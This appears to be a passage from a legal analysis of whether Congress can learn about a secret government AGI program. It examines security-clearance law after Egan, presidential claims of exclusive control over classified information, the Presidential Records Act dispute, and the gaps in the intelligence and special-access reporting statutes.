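Courts also disagree about what kind of limit *Egan* imposes. In *Dored Shiba v. Markwayne Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in April 2026, the immigration agency had offered Shiba a job that depended on a security clearance, then withdrew the offer when he still had no clearance after a year. Shiba claimed that the agency had stalled to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints, according to HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance*. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, the legal power to decide it. The Seventh Circuit disagreed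 with that reasoning and called *Egan* "a rule of mandatory deference" that in practice prevents review but leaves the court's jurisdiction intact.

The difference can matter because a court must dismiss a case outside its jurisdiction even if neither side asks it to. A rule of deference also seems easier for Congress to change than a limit imposed by the Constitution. The difference did not help Shiba, whose case the Seventh Circuit still threw out.

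### Taking clearances away

In March 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers. Clearance cases usually begin instead with a security officer's doubts about one person. The memorandum named 14 people besides Zaid, and the administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials that August, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). In spring 2025 Trump also signed orders penalizing four law firms (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey), in part by suspending their lawyers' clearances.

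Zaid had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called him a "sleazeball" and later suggested that someone should sue him, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In the March memorandum, Trump said only that Zaid's access to secrets was no longer in the "national interest". The agencies then revoked his clearance without the individual review they normally give.

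Zaid sued, and the government replied that *Egan* left the court nothing to review. On December 23, 2025, Judge Ali rejected that argument and blocked the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid. Ali accepted that the executive branch alone decides who qualifies for a clearance, but held that this does not let it make the decision "however it wants". Zaid complained that the government had skipped the usual process to punish him for his clients. He was not asking the court to weigh a security judgment, because no agency had made one. Ali found that punishing Zaid for his clients was the only reason for the revocation, and that he would probably win on free speech, due process and the right to counsel. Ali also cited against the government its own 1987 brief in *Egan*, in which the Justice Department agreed that the Board could check whether an agency had clearance procedures and had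 followed them.

Four other judges in the same court had already struck down the orders against the law firms. The Justice Department appealed all five rulings, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments on May 14, 2026. Abhishek Kambli, arguing for the government, said of the President's clearance decisions, "It is not reviewable." *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that Kambli applied this even to an order aimed at all Asians or Hispanics, or at all Catholics or Jews. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that, in the government's view, courts could not step in even if the President revoked a clearance because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

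This position has some logic, because if judges may ask why the President revoked a clearance, anyone who loses one can allege a bad motive, and the court then has to examine the security reasons to test that claim. *Lee* rules out that inquiry when an agency has assessed the person individually. Paul Clement, arguing for the firms, said that *Lee* did not apply because it was about specific individuals, while these orders covered everyone at a firm. They even covered people about to serve as military reserve officers. Clement also pointed out that the government did not try to defend the suspensions on their merits.

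Two of the three judges, Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, asked whether a President could restrict a group's access because he disliked the group or because of its racial makeup. The third, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). A former Justice Department lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* thought the clearance revocations had a slightly better chance of surviving than the rest of the orders. Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but the D.C. Circuit does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026.

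Even a complete victory for Zaid might not protect him for long. The Justice Department told Judge Ali in January that it would obey the injunction, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke his clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. If an agency did so after an individual review and gave a security reason, a court probably could not review the merits of that reason under *Lee*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reported that Kambli also argued that the President is not bound by the substance of an existing order. This argument matters because much of the usual clearance process comes from executive orders.

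### Who could be shut out of a secret AGI program

An administration could use its control over clearances to choose who could work on a secret AGI program and who could look into it. Suppose an engineer complained that her managers were ignoring a dangerous test result, and her agency then revoked her clearance. She would lose her access immediately and probably her job soon afterward. If she appealed to the Board, it could review whether the agency had followed its procedures but not whether she was a security risk. To get further in court, she would have to show that the process was flawed, as Zaid did.

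The agency might also be able to cite a lawful reason. Blackmun noted that an official may deny a clearance for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. An AI researcher with parents in China could lose a clearance on that ground, and a court would have trouble telling whether it was the real reason. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, so excluding even a handful of these experts could leave the program with no independent expert.

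*Egan* gives private employers less protection from lawsuits than it gives the government. A contractor that runs the Idaho National Laboratory, where the government stores spent nuclear fuel, revoked a security officer's fitness-for-duty certification and fired him. A jury found that the contractor had discriminated against him, and a unanimous appeals court panel upheld the verdict in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026). The contractor had argued that *Egan* barred the case, but the court distinguished revoking this certification from a clearance decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An AI company working on a secret program therefore could not avoid every employment lawsuit by calling a firing a security matter. But if the government itself revoked the employee's clearance, *Egan* would apply.

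Intelligence officers may also have more protection against losing their jobs than against losing their clearances. In July 2026 a divided appeals court panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers fired over diversity and accessibility assignments appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. In August the government asked the full court to review that decision.

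Lawyers could lose their clearances too. After Zaid lost his, the government denied him access to a whistleblower complaint he had helped his client file, and he turned away new clients. A worker who thought an AGI program was breaking the law might struggle to find a lawyer cleared to read the evidence. Clement told the D.C. Circuit that the orders made lawyers choose between keeping a clearance and suing the administration. Government investigators also need clearances, and in 2006 a Justice Department team ended its inquiry into a secret surveillance program because its investigators were denied clearances.

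*Egan* therefore gives an administration a great deal of control over the people involved in a program. It does not establish that a President could refuse to comply with a law requiring him to send the program's test results to Congress. Such a law would raise the question of whether Congress can make the President share information he wants to keep secret, which the Court did not have to answer in 1988. Answering it would not require a court or a board to decide whether an engineer was trustworthy.

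## Can Congress order the President to share classified information?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a President may disobey a statute that orders him to give Congress classified information. Congress has passed many such statutes, and Presidents of both parties have usually complied while denying that they had to, so the dispute rarely reaches court. Most of the law comes from Justice Department opinions that no court has reviewed and from remarks courts made while deciding other issues.

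### What the President's lawyers have claimed

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) bluntly stated the exclusive-control view in a November 1996 memorandum to the CIA. Christopher Schroeder, the office's acting head, wrote that the President must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over intelligence and other national security information. He reasoned that the President commands the armed forces, runs the executive branch and is the country's "sole organ" in dealing with other nations. The memorandum made no exception for Congress. The key passages appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998), the record of two hearings. The Justice Department had used much the same words in a 1989 Supreme Court brief.

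Schroeder was objecting to laws that let federal employees take information to Congress without their superiors' permission. In 1997 the Senate tried to go further, voting 98 to 1 for a bill that would have required the President to tell intelligence employees that they could give Congress classified evidence of misconduct. The Clinton administration called that provision unconstitutional, and Congress settled for a nonbinding statement that the two branches had "equal standing" in handling such information.

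When senators tried again, Randolph Moss of the same office made the President's case most carefully, in the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998). Moss conceded in a footnote that Congress has some authority over classified information. He objected that the Senate bill would let any employee with access decide what Congress saw, whatever the effect on the President's duties. He accepted a House bill on the same subject because it let agency heads withhold a complaint "in the exceptional case", as long as they promptly told the intelligence committees why.

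This objection is weaker against a law that orders the President himself to report, because he would still choose who wrote the report and how it reached the committees. But a firm reporting deadline would take away his freedom to decide, case by case, whether Congress should have a particular secret, a freedom Moss also argued he must have.

John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, considered a congressional reporting deadline in *Presidential Authority to Protect National Security Information* (2003). A statute required several agencies to keep three congressional committees "fully and currently informed" about the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which meant reporting information within 60 days of learning it. The administration had sensitive information of this kind, and Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked Yoo whether the President could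 keep it from Congress, without telling him what it was or which country it concerned. Yoo answered that the President could. Lawyers normally try to read a statute so that it does not conflict with the Constitution, so Yoo read this one as not applying whenever the President concluded that telling Congress could harm national security. He read the main intelligence reporting laws the same way.

This method is more useful to a President than openly challenging the statute, because the law stays on the books and appears to be working. Under the House bill that Moss accepted, the committees would at least have learned that someone had withheld something. Yoo required no notice, and his opinion stayed secret until 2015. The opinion's present standing is unclear. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Status of Certain OLC Opinions Issued in the Aftermath* (2009) disowned certain propositions about presidential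 and congressional power from the office's 2001–2003 opinions, but the letter that released Yoo's opinion six years later did not describe it as withdrawn.

Presidents also make these claims in signing statements, the written comments they issue when they sign bills. In May 2017 Trump signed a spending law that barred the Defense Department from starting a new special access program without giving the congressional defense committees 30 days' notice. Trump wrote that he expected to give the notice "in most situations as a matter of comity" (courtesy between the branches), but that he might sometimes have to act promptly while protecting "extraordinarily sensitive" information. The Federation of American Scientists thought the notice requirement was well within Congress's power. A signing statement does not change the law, but officials can see from it how the President wants them to read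 the law. If the Defense Department set up an AGI program as a special access program, Congress might first hear of the program through this notice. If the President decided to skip the notice, Congress would have no easy way to find out.

### Why the President might need the last word

The practical case starts with military command. Yoo reasoned that a President who may order a secret operation must also be able to take the steps needed to keep it from failing. Suppose a classified model had found a way into another country's military networks. If a report on the model's capabilities leaked, that country might learn which weaknesses to fix.

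A similar argument for presidential secrecy concerns diplomacy. Moss quoted John Jay, who argued in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the President to keep a secret but would not trust the Senate, "and still less" a large popular assembly. George Washington told the House in 1796 that publishing the concessions considered in one negotiation could damage later ones. Allies that shared intelligence about a rival's AI program might also trust the President more than Congress to keep it secret.

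Moss's main argument was that disclosure rules are hard to write in advance. Legislators who draft a reporting law must guess which secrets will be safe to share years later, while the President can judge the danger when it arises, and sometimes must do so quickly. This argument is stronger for AI because few people can say which details of a model's abilities will be dangerous to know in three years. A list of required disclosures could therefore become outdated.

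These are good reasons to be careful about what goes into a report, but weaker reasons to let one side decide alone. The Federation of American Scientists, in *OLC*, pointed out that Yoo used the word "disclosure" for reports that would reach Congress through classified channels, and never explained how such a report could do harm if it stayed secret. Yoo could have answered that every extra reader adds some risk, but the executive branch leaks too. Senator Pat Roberts said at the 1998 hearings that the executive branch was "under water in some cases" on leaks. Many engineers, contractors and officials would already know about an AGI program of any size, so adding the members of two committees with secure rooms and cleared staff would probably raise the risk only slightly.

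### What Congress can claim

Peter Raven-Hansen of George Washington University and William Banks of Syracuse University argued to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, from the text of the Constitution, that the President and Congress share power over national security information. No clause gives the President control of that information. Lawyers infer his control from his command of the armed forces, but Congress's powers to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces support the same kind of inference for Congress. The only clause that expressly allows government secrecy lets the two chambers of Congress leave parts of their journals unpublished.

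Louis Fisher, who also studied how courts had misread *Egan*, attacked the "sole organ" argument. The phrase comes from a speech John Marshall gave as a congressman in 1800, defending President John Adams for carrying out an extradition treaty that the Senate had approved. Marshall meant that the President speaks for the country once the branches have settled its policy. In 1936 the Supreme Court quoted the phrase in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* as if it meant that the President could make policy alone. Marshall did not believe this. As Chief Justice in 1804, he held that a statute about seizing ships prevailed over a President's conflicting instructions.

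Congress has also legislated about secrecy since the modern classification system began. Franklin Roosevelt cited a statute as his authority when he issued the first presidential classification order in 1940. A 1951 law against disclosing communications intelligence did not bar officials from giving it to congressional committees that lawfully demanded it. In 1994 Congress ordered the President to set procedures for access to classified information and specified some of what they had to include. Bill Clinton complied, and Raven-Hansen and Banks knew of no constitutional protest from him. A later President could reply that Clinton complied to avoid a dispute and did not concede that Congress had this power.

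The Supreme Court has twice written as though Congress may regulate classified information. One passage is *Egan*'s exception for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". The other is in *EPA v. Mink* (1973), in which Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress sued under the Freedom of Information Act for papers about an underground nuclear test. They lost because the Court read the act as accepting the executive branch's classification decisions. But the majority added that Congress could have ordered new classification procedures or "established its own procedures", subject to whatever limits executive privilege might impose. In 1974 Congress amended the act, over President Gerald Ford's veto, so that judges could check whether officials had classified a document properly. The Court did not need either passage to decide the case before it, so a lawyer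 who dismisses *Egan*'s language about presidential power as a remark has equal reason to be wary of relying on *Mink*.

*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) is better authority, because the Court had to decide whether a statute about a President's records was valid. Shortly after Richard Nixon resigned, he made an agreement with the head of the General Services Administration that would have let Nixon order White House tapes destroyed. Congress passed a law putting the tapes and some 42 million pages of documents in government custody, and Nixon sued. The Court upheld the law. It asked whether the law kept the executive branch from doing its constitutional job and, if so, whether an overriding need within Congress's own powers justified that effect. It also noted "abundant statutory precedent" for laws regulating executive branch documents and requiring their disclosure.

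Under that test, courts weigh the needs of both branches, which they could not do if the President's control were absolute. But the Nixon law left the papers with executive branch archivists and let Presidents keep claiming privilege. The Court did not hold that Congress could read military secrets over a sitting President's objection.

### Requests and statutes

Both sides cite the same early history. In 1792 the House investigated the defeat of General Arthur St. Clair's army by Native American forces and asked for the government's papers. Washington's cabinet agreed that he should refuse to release papers if doing so "would injure the public", but then found none that he needed to withhold. Fisher treats the episode as proof that Congress gets what it needs for an investigation, while Moss thinks it proves that the President decides. Moss notes that the House then reworded its request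 to cover only papers "of a public nature". Four years later James Madison, then a congressman, accepted that a President could sometimes withhold information from the House.

This history favors the exclusive-control view, but it is only weak evidence that a President may disobey a statute. Presidents since Washington have kept documents from Congress, and Congress has often stopped pressing for them. Nearly all these cases involved a request from one chamber or a committee. A statute, by contrast, has passed both chambers, and either a President signed it or two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto.

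Robert Jackson took two positions that illustrate the difference and can both be right. In 1941, as Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, he refused to give a House committee FBI records on wartime labor unrest, partly on national security grounds. Eleven years later, as a Supreme Court justice, he wrote the opinion that lawyers most often use against Presidents who defy statutes.

### The case the Supreme Court sent back

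The Court came close to the question in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989). Ronald Reagan had directed employees with access to classified information to sign nondisclosure agreements or risk losing their clearances. Members of Congress thought the terms were vague and feared that employees would stop talking to them, so Congress barred spending federal money to carry out the policy. In 1988 Judge Oliver Gasch held that this restriction unconstitutionally interfered with the President's control of national security information. As far as Raven-Hansen and Banks could tell, no federal court had struck down a spending law for intruding on executive power before.

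The House and Senate both filed briefs against the ruling. At the Supreme Court, Edwin Kneedler of the Justice Department repeatedly cited the President's constitutional role. One of the justices interrupted him to say that the Constitution also gives Congress the power to provide for a navy and the armed forces, and that classified information is often highly relevant to that task.

A month later the Court threw out Gasch's decision without saying who was right. Gasch had skipped the simpler question of whether the agreements violated the spending restriction. If they did not, the two branches had no conflict for him to settle. The justices told him not to rule on the powers of Congress and the President unless he had to, and Gasch then dismissed the case on other grounds.

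The case set no precedent for either side, though the view that the President has exclusive control lost a precedent that had supported it. The case also suggests that judges hearing a dispute over an AGI reporting law would first look for a reading of the law under which the President had not broken it. If Congress required a report on "significant" AI capabilities, for example, a court could accept the administration's view of what was significant without deciding the constitutional question.

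### Executive privilege

Executive privilege is separate from control over classified information. Officials classify information because its release could cause harm, while a President can claim privilege over particular documents or conversations whether or not they are classified. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized a presumptive privilege for a President's communications with his advisers, so that they can speak frankly, but ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes because they were needed for a criminal trial. The Court noted that Nixon had not claimed that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets. It said that courts have shown Presidents "the utmost deference" on such secrets.

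The executive branch has read that passage as support for withholding secrets from Congress. William Rehnquist, the future Chief Justice, had already co-written a 1969 memorandum saying that a President could withhold national security information from Congress if he judged its disclosure "incompatible with the public interest". But the Nixon case concerned a subpoena in a criminal prosecution. The Court did not say how much Congress must defer to a President when deciding whether to fund a weapon or go to war.

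The strength of a privilege claim over an AGI program's records would depend heavily on the document. A memo from the national security adviser urging the President to deploy a model is the kind of advice the privilege exists to protect. The model's test scores contain no advice, so a President would have to argue that they are military secrets and that the privilege for such secrets applies even against committees that routinely handle them.

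### A secrecy law that Congress wrote

Congress has already built one secrecy system of its own. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in the category is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, and it stays secret unless officials remove it from the category. Under Obama's classification order, by contrast, information is classified only if an official decides to classify it and the government owns or controls it. When Congress first created the Restricted Data category in 1946, it also set up a joint committee on atomic energy and ordered the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed".

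The rules for Restricted Data are hard to reconcile with the view that only the President may regulate national security information. This information is as sensitive as any the government has, and Congress decided by statute what counts as secret and how officials may release it. Presidents have worked within that system for 80 years. Their lawyers can answer that the statute helps the President protect secrets, which is easier to justify than forcing him to share them.

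Congress could put AGI secrets under a similar law, as the paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests. The main benefit for congressional oversight is that Congress could name the committees entitled to the information in the same section that made it secret. An administration that relied on the law to silence a company's researchers would find it harder to argue that the rest of the law did not bind it.

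The category would be very hard to define. Nuclear weapons depend on particular materials and designs, but a dangerous AI system shares much of what makes an ordinary commercial one work. If Congress drew the category broadly, a researcher could break the law by having an idea, and outside scientists who study whether these systems are safe might have to stop publishing. The First Amendment problem is also unresolved. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

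An AGI secrecy act would also leave gaps. Congress might define the model's design and test results as restricted, while the President could classify its uses as military or intelligence operations under his own executive order. And the act would not stop a President from claiming a constitutional right to withhold even the restricted material from the committees.

### A reporting law put to the test

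Suppose Congress passes a law requiring the President to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report every 90 days on the capabilities of any AGI program, including its results on tests for dangerous abilities. The law has no exceptions. The President then starts an AGI program and sends the committees no reports.

Courts would probably analyze this with the framework that Justice Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Jackson, agreeing with the result, wrote that a President's power depends partly on what Congress has done:

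| What Congress has done | The President's power | An AGI program in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized his action | At its greatest, because he has his own power and whatever Congress gave him | The Secretary of Defense lawfully waives normal reporting for a special access program |
| Said nothing | In a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have authority | No statute covers the program's test results, and the President keeps them |
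| Forbidden his action | At its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own power minus any that Congress has over the subject | The 90-day law applies, and the President sends nothing |

*Egan*'s passage on the President's constitutional authority helps him most when Congress has said nothing, and Fisher places *Egan* itself in that category. The 90-day law would move the dispute to the bottom row. Yoo's opinion did not mention *Youngstown*, a serious omission in advice about withholding information that a statute required the government to report.

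A President who defies a statute can still win in court, but only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the subject. The President won on that ground in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had ordered the State Department to let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports, which contradicted the President's policy on the city's status. The Court held that the President alone may recognize foreign governments and their territory, but it declined to accept the Justice Department's broader claim of exclusive power over diplomacy.

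In the AGI case, the President would have to show that withholding the reports was part of a similarly exclusive power. The obvious candidate is military command, but his argument is weakest there. A report on what a model can do would leave him free to decide how to use it, just as a general who tells a committee the range of a missile still decides when to fire it. Congress also needs the information for decisions of its own, such as whether to pay for the program and whether to restrict its use for surveillance. And if a President may ignore a reporting law whenever he thinks that obeying it *could* cause harm, every such law is optional, which is hard to reconcile with *Egan*'s exception for Congress.

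Congress would have trouble defending the absence of any exceptions. Suppose the next report would reveal that the program tested its model against a system that a spy, still in place, stole from a rival. Moss could point out that Congress's own intelligence laws let agencies protect such sources. Raven-Hansen and Banks, who supported disclosure, conceded that a general need for oversight might not outweigh a specific need for secrecy. Congress also could not cite a Supreme Court decision that made a President give it a military secret.

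On these arguments, the law would probably be valid in most situations, because it requires the President to report capabilities rather than the details of current operations, and to report them to committees that can keep secrets. A court might still excuse him from reporting a particular fact, such as the spy's existence. To withhold everything, he would have to persuade the court to accept the exclusive-control view, which no Supreme Court decision requires it to accept.

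### The fight over the President's own records

The Trump administration has since attacked the most useful precedent for the shared-power view. On April 1, 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* that the President "need not further comply" with that act. The act, which Congress passed in 1978, makes a President's official records public property, requires him to document his decisions, and gives the records to the national archivist when he leaves office. Most become public within 12 years, although Presidents can still claim privilege.

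Gaiser argued that Presidents had owned their papers for nearly two centuries, and that Congress had always negotiated for the ones it wanted. He wrote that Congress may demand information only to help it make laws, and that collecting every presidential record forever serves no particular law. He compared the act to a law requiring Supreme Court justices to preserve their papers, which he thought nobody would accept. He argued that the 1977 *Nixon* decision was wrong, and that it did not apply here anyway because it concerned one disgraced former President and a real danger that he would destroy evidence.

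Gaiser's use of history is lopsided. He treated Congress's inaction before 1974 as evidence that it lacked the power to regulate presidential records, but discounted later Presidents' compliance with the 1978 act because it might have reflected only a wish to avoid conflict. His own office, OLC, had told Congress in 1978 that making these papers public property was not open to serious challenge. Gaiser said that testimony had "not withstood the test of time", and OLC is free to change its position, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

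Watchdog groups and historians sued, and on May 20 Judge John Bates issued an injunction against the administration, which the government appealed. In August American Oversight and the American Historical Association, with Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked the D.C. Circuit to leave the injunction in place. American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) accused the administration of seeking unchecked power to hide or destroy records. Gaiser had anticipated this concern and argued that courts should presume that Presidents act in good faith. A week later, lawmakers, national security veterans and former national archivists filed three briefs supporting the plaintiffs, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists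 Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on October 16. The judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of the President's authority over his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer quoted in NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), described the administration's challenge as part of a long series of efforts to cut back laws passed after Watergate. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

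### What the records opinion would mean for reporting laws

Gaiser's opinion is about White House papers, and he did not claim that reporting laws in general are invalid. Much of his reasoning would still apply to a law about an AGI program, and some of it would help Congress.

He relied on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about congressional subpoenas for Trump's financial records. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress has a real legislative purpose, whether it could get the information elsewhere, whether it has asked for more than it needs, and how much the demand burdens the President. The 90-day law would do fairly well on these points. Congress could say exactly which decisions about money and surveillance the reports would inform. It could not get the information elsewhere, because the government had classified it. The law would ask for test results instead of every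 document, and the program's staff would presumably already have them.

Gaiser's other objections would be harder for Congress to answer. He faulted the records act for binding all future Presidents before Congress knew what it was looking for, and a standing order to report every 90 days does something similar. He also listed national defense among the President's exclusive functions and said Congress may not oversee how the President exercises them. He qualified this in a footnote, acknowledging that these powers often "closely abut areas in which Congress may legislate". Congress would cite that footnote if an administration used the main text to justify hiding an AGI program.

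The opinion would also weaken Congress's ability to control the executive branch through spending. Gaiser accepted that Congress may limit how a department uses its money, but denied that it can use funding to control the President's own powers. If running an AGI program counted as national defense as Gaiser uses the term, a law that cut off the program's money until Congress received the reports would face the same constitutional objection as the reporting law.

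Gaiser's most important distinction was between the White House and the agencies. Congress creates agencies and can abolish them, so he allowed that it "might potentially" have power over their records. He argued that it has no such power over the President or his close advisers, because it did not create the presidency. A reporting law would therefore be less vulnerable to this argument if it required reports from the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence rather than from the President.

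An administration could respond by running more of the program from the White House. The Trump administration has already moved its AI testing center closer to the White House. An agency would still have to run the computers and pay the contractors, and Congress could ask the agency for test results. But the President's advisers might decide what the model was for, whose orders it should follow and when to use it. If the D.C. Circuit accepts Gaiser's reasoning, Congress could not require the advisers to keep a record of those decisions.

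## What must the executive branch already tell Congress, and where are the gaps?

Even if every reporting statute binds the President, Congress would learn about a secret AGI program only if one of those statutes covered it. The main statutes apply to particular activities, such as gathering intelligence, carrying out covert action abroad or running a special access program. None of them requires the executive branch to report what its AI systems can do. Who in Congress heard about an AGI program, and when, would therefore depend mostly on which agency ran it and how officials described it.

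### The intelligence committees

The broadest duty is in section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are planning. The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and what he is doing to correct it. Executive branch lawyers decide what counts as illegal, which limits this second duty. The executive branch also does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

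Section 3092 of the U.S. Code places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence activities. These officials must report significant planned activities and significant intelligence failures in writing, giving the relevant facts and explaining why the activity or failure matters. If either committee asks for material about an intelligence activity, they must supply what they have, including the legal basis for the activity. The right to request material would be the committees' most useful power over an AGI program at an intelligence agency. If the committees knew enough about the program to ask, they could request the model's test scores, its instructions and the records of its failures.

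Agencies must provide all this only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters", from unauthorized disclosure. Congress tried to keep this exception small by adding in section 3091 that officials can't use the law to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. But an official could still argue that a briefing would make a later leak more likely, and neither section defines "exceptionally sensitive matters". A model that could break into foreign military networks would surely qualify. An agency could more easily defend using the exception to leave out a detail, such as how it got into a particular network, than to hide a whole program.

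Other words in these sections are vague too. "Currently" does not mean any particular number of days, and an agency might decide that a surprising test score is not "significant" until someone plans to use the model. Section 3091 says only that "intelligence activities" include covert actions and financial intelligence. Using a model to sort intercepted messages would plainly be an intelligence activity, but an agency still training a general-purpose model might call the work computer research. If the NSA were doing the training, the committees would have the better argument, but they might not learn of the training in time to make it.

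Congress's control of spending gives the committees another way to find out about a secret AGI program. Section 3094, next to the covert action rules in the U.S. Code, lets intelligence agencies spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized that use or one of a few exceptions applies. An agency that wants to use money Congress approved for something else must notify the appropriate committees. A committee that read the budget request closely would probably notice a new data center, but it might not notice if an agency adapted an existing model on computers the agency already owned.

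### Controlled access programs

Intelligence agencies put some of their most closely guarded work in controlled access programs, which resemble the special access programs of other departments. Congress wrote separate rules for them in 2022 and tightened the rules in December 2024. Under section 3091a of the U.S. Code, an agency may not create such a program, or even a new compartment inside one, until it notifies several groups:

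- the two intelligence committees
- the House and Senate appropriations committees
- the four party leaders, who are the Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate

The agency also may not spend national intelligence money on the new program until it gives this notice. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the same groups on every controlled access program at least twice a year and whenever one of the committees or leaders asks.

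The law also makes it harder to hide a program by moving it. An agency must give notice before it transfers a capability out of a controlled access program, for example to a special access program at the Defense Department. It can skip the notice only to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or to maintain access during a reorganization.

This section has no "due regard" exception and no waiver for new programs, which makes it the best current law for a committee trying to find out about an AGI program. But it defines a controlled access program by referring to a directive on the Director of National Intelligence's website, "or successor directive", so a Director could change which programs the law covers by rewriting the directive. An agency could also run the AGI work inside an existing compartment. It would then have nothing new to announce, and members would have to wait up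 to six months for the next briefing. The briefing must describe the program's activity and document its outcomes, but the law does not specifically require test results.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an effort to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Before one begins, the President must issue a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part and specify whether outsiders will be involved. In an emergency, the President may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code normally requires him to report the finding to both intelligence committees in writing, as soon as possible after he approves it and before the action starts.

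If the President determines that limiting access to the finding is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", he can show it only to the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. These eight are known as the Gang of Eight (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2018). The President must give them written reasons for the limit. After 180 days, he must either show the finding to every member of the intelligence committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. Congress set no maximum number of renewals, so the limit could last as long as the covert action does.

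Since 2010, when the President gives a finding only to the leaders, he has had to tell the other committee members that he did so and give them a general description of the finding. The description must be consistent with his reasons for secrecy, so it could be very vague. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), observers described some earlier limited notices as oral and often cursory. Congress has since required that it receive findings in writing, but eight busy people who cannot discuss the document with most of their colleagues are still not well placed to judge an AI system.

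A President can also act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand, but must then inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The law sets no specific deadline.

Building an AGI system would not be a covert action by itself, but using one could be. If a model broke into a rival foreign laboratory's computers and copied its AI system, that would normally count as gathering intelligence, which the definition of covert action excludes. If the model also secretly damaged the original, the operation could need a presidential finding, unless officials called it a traditional military activity, which the definition also excludes. The statute forbids covert action intended to influence US political processes, public opinion, policies or media, so no finding could lawfully approve using the system for that purpose.

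The Gang of Eight procedure applies only to covert actions. Section 3092 contains no similar permission for other intelligence activities. If a President told only the eight leaders that the NSA was training an AGI system, he would have to rely on the "due regard" exception or claim a constitutional power to justify leaving out the rest of the committees.

### Special access programs

The Defense Department's main duty to report on special access programs is in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The department reports to the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations, and to the appropriations subcommittees on defense. It may not start a program until 30 days after notifying them. It must also tell them, usually 14 days in advance, when it plans to change a program's classification or publish information about it.

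The section also requires two annual reports. One briefly describes each program, its milestones and its costs, and the other explains why the department created each new program. But according to a note in the Code, these requirements ended on December 31, 2021, under a law passed in 2016. The department could still give the committees the same information, and they could still demand it before approving the budget, though the statute may no longer set a date for it.

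The Secretary of Defense can also waive a requirement to include particular information in a report if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must do this case by case and give the information and his reasons to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. This waiver authority is the legal basis for waived special access programs.

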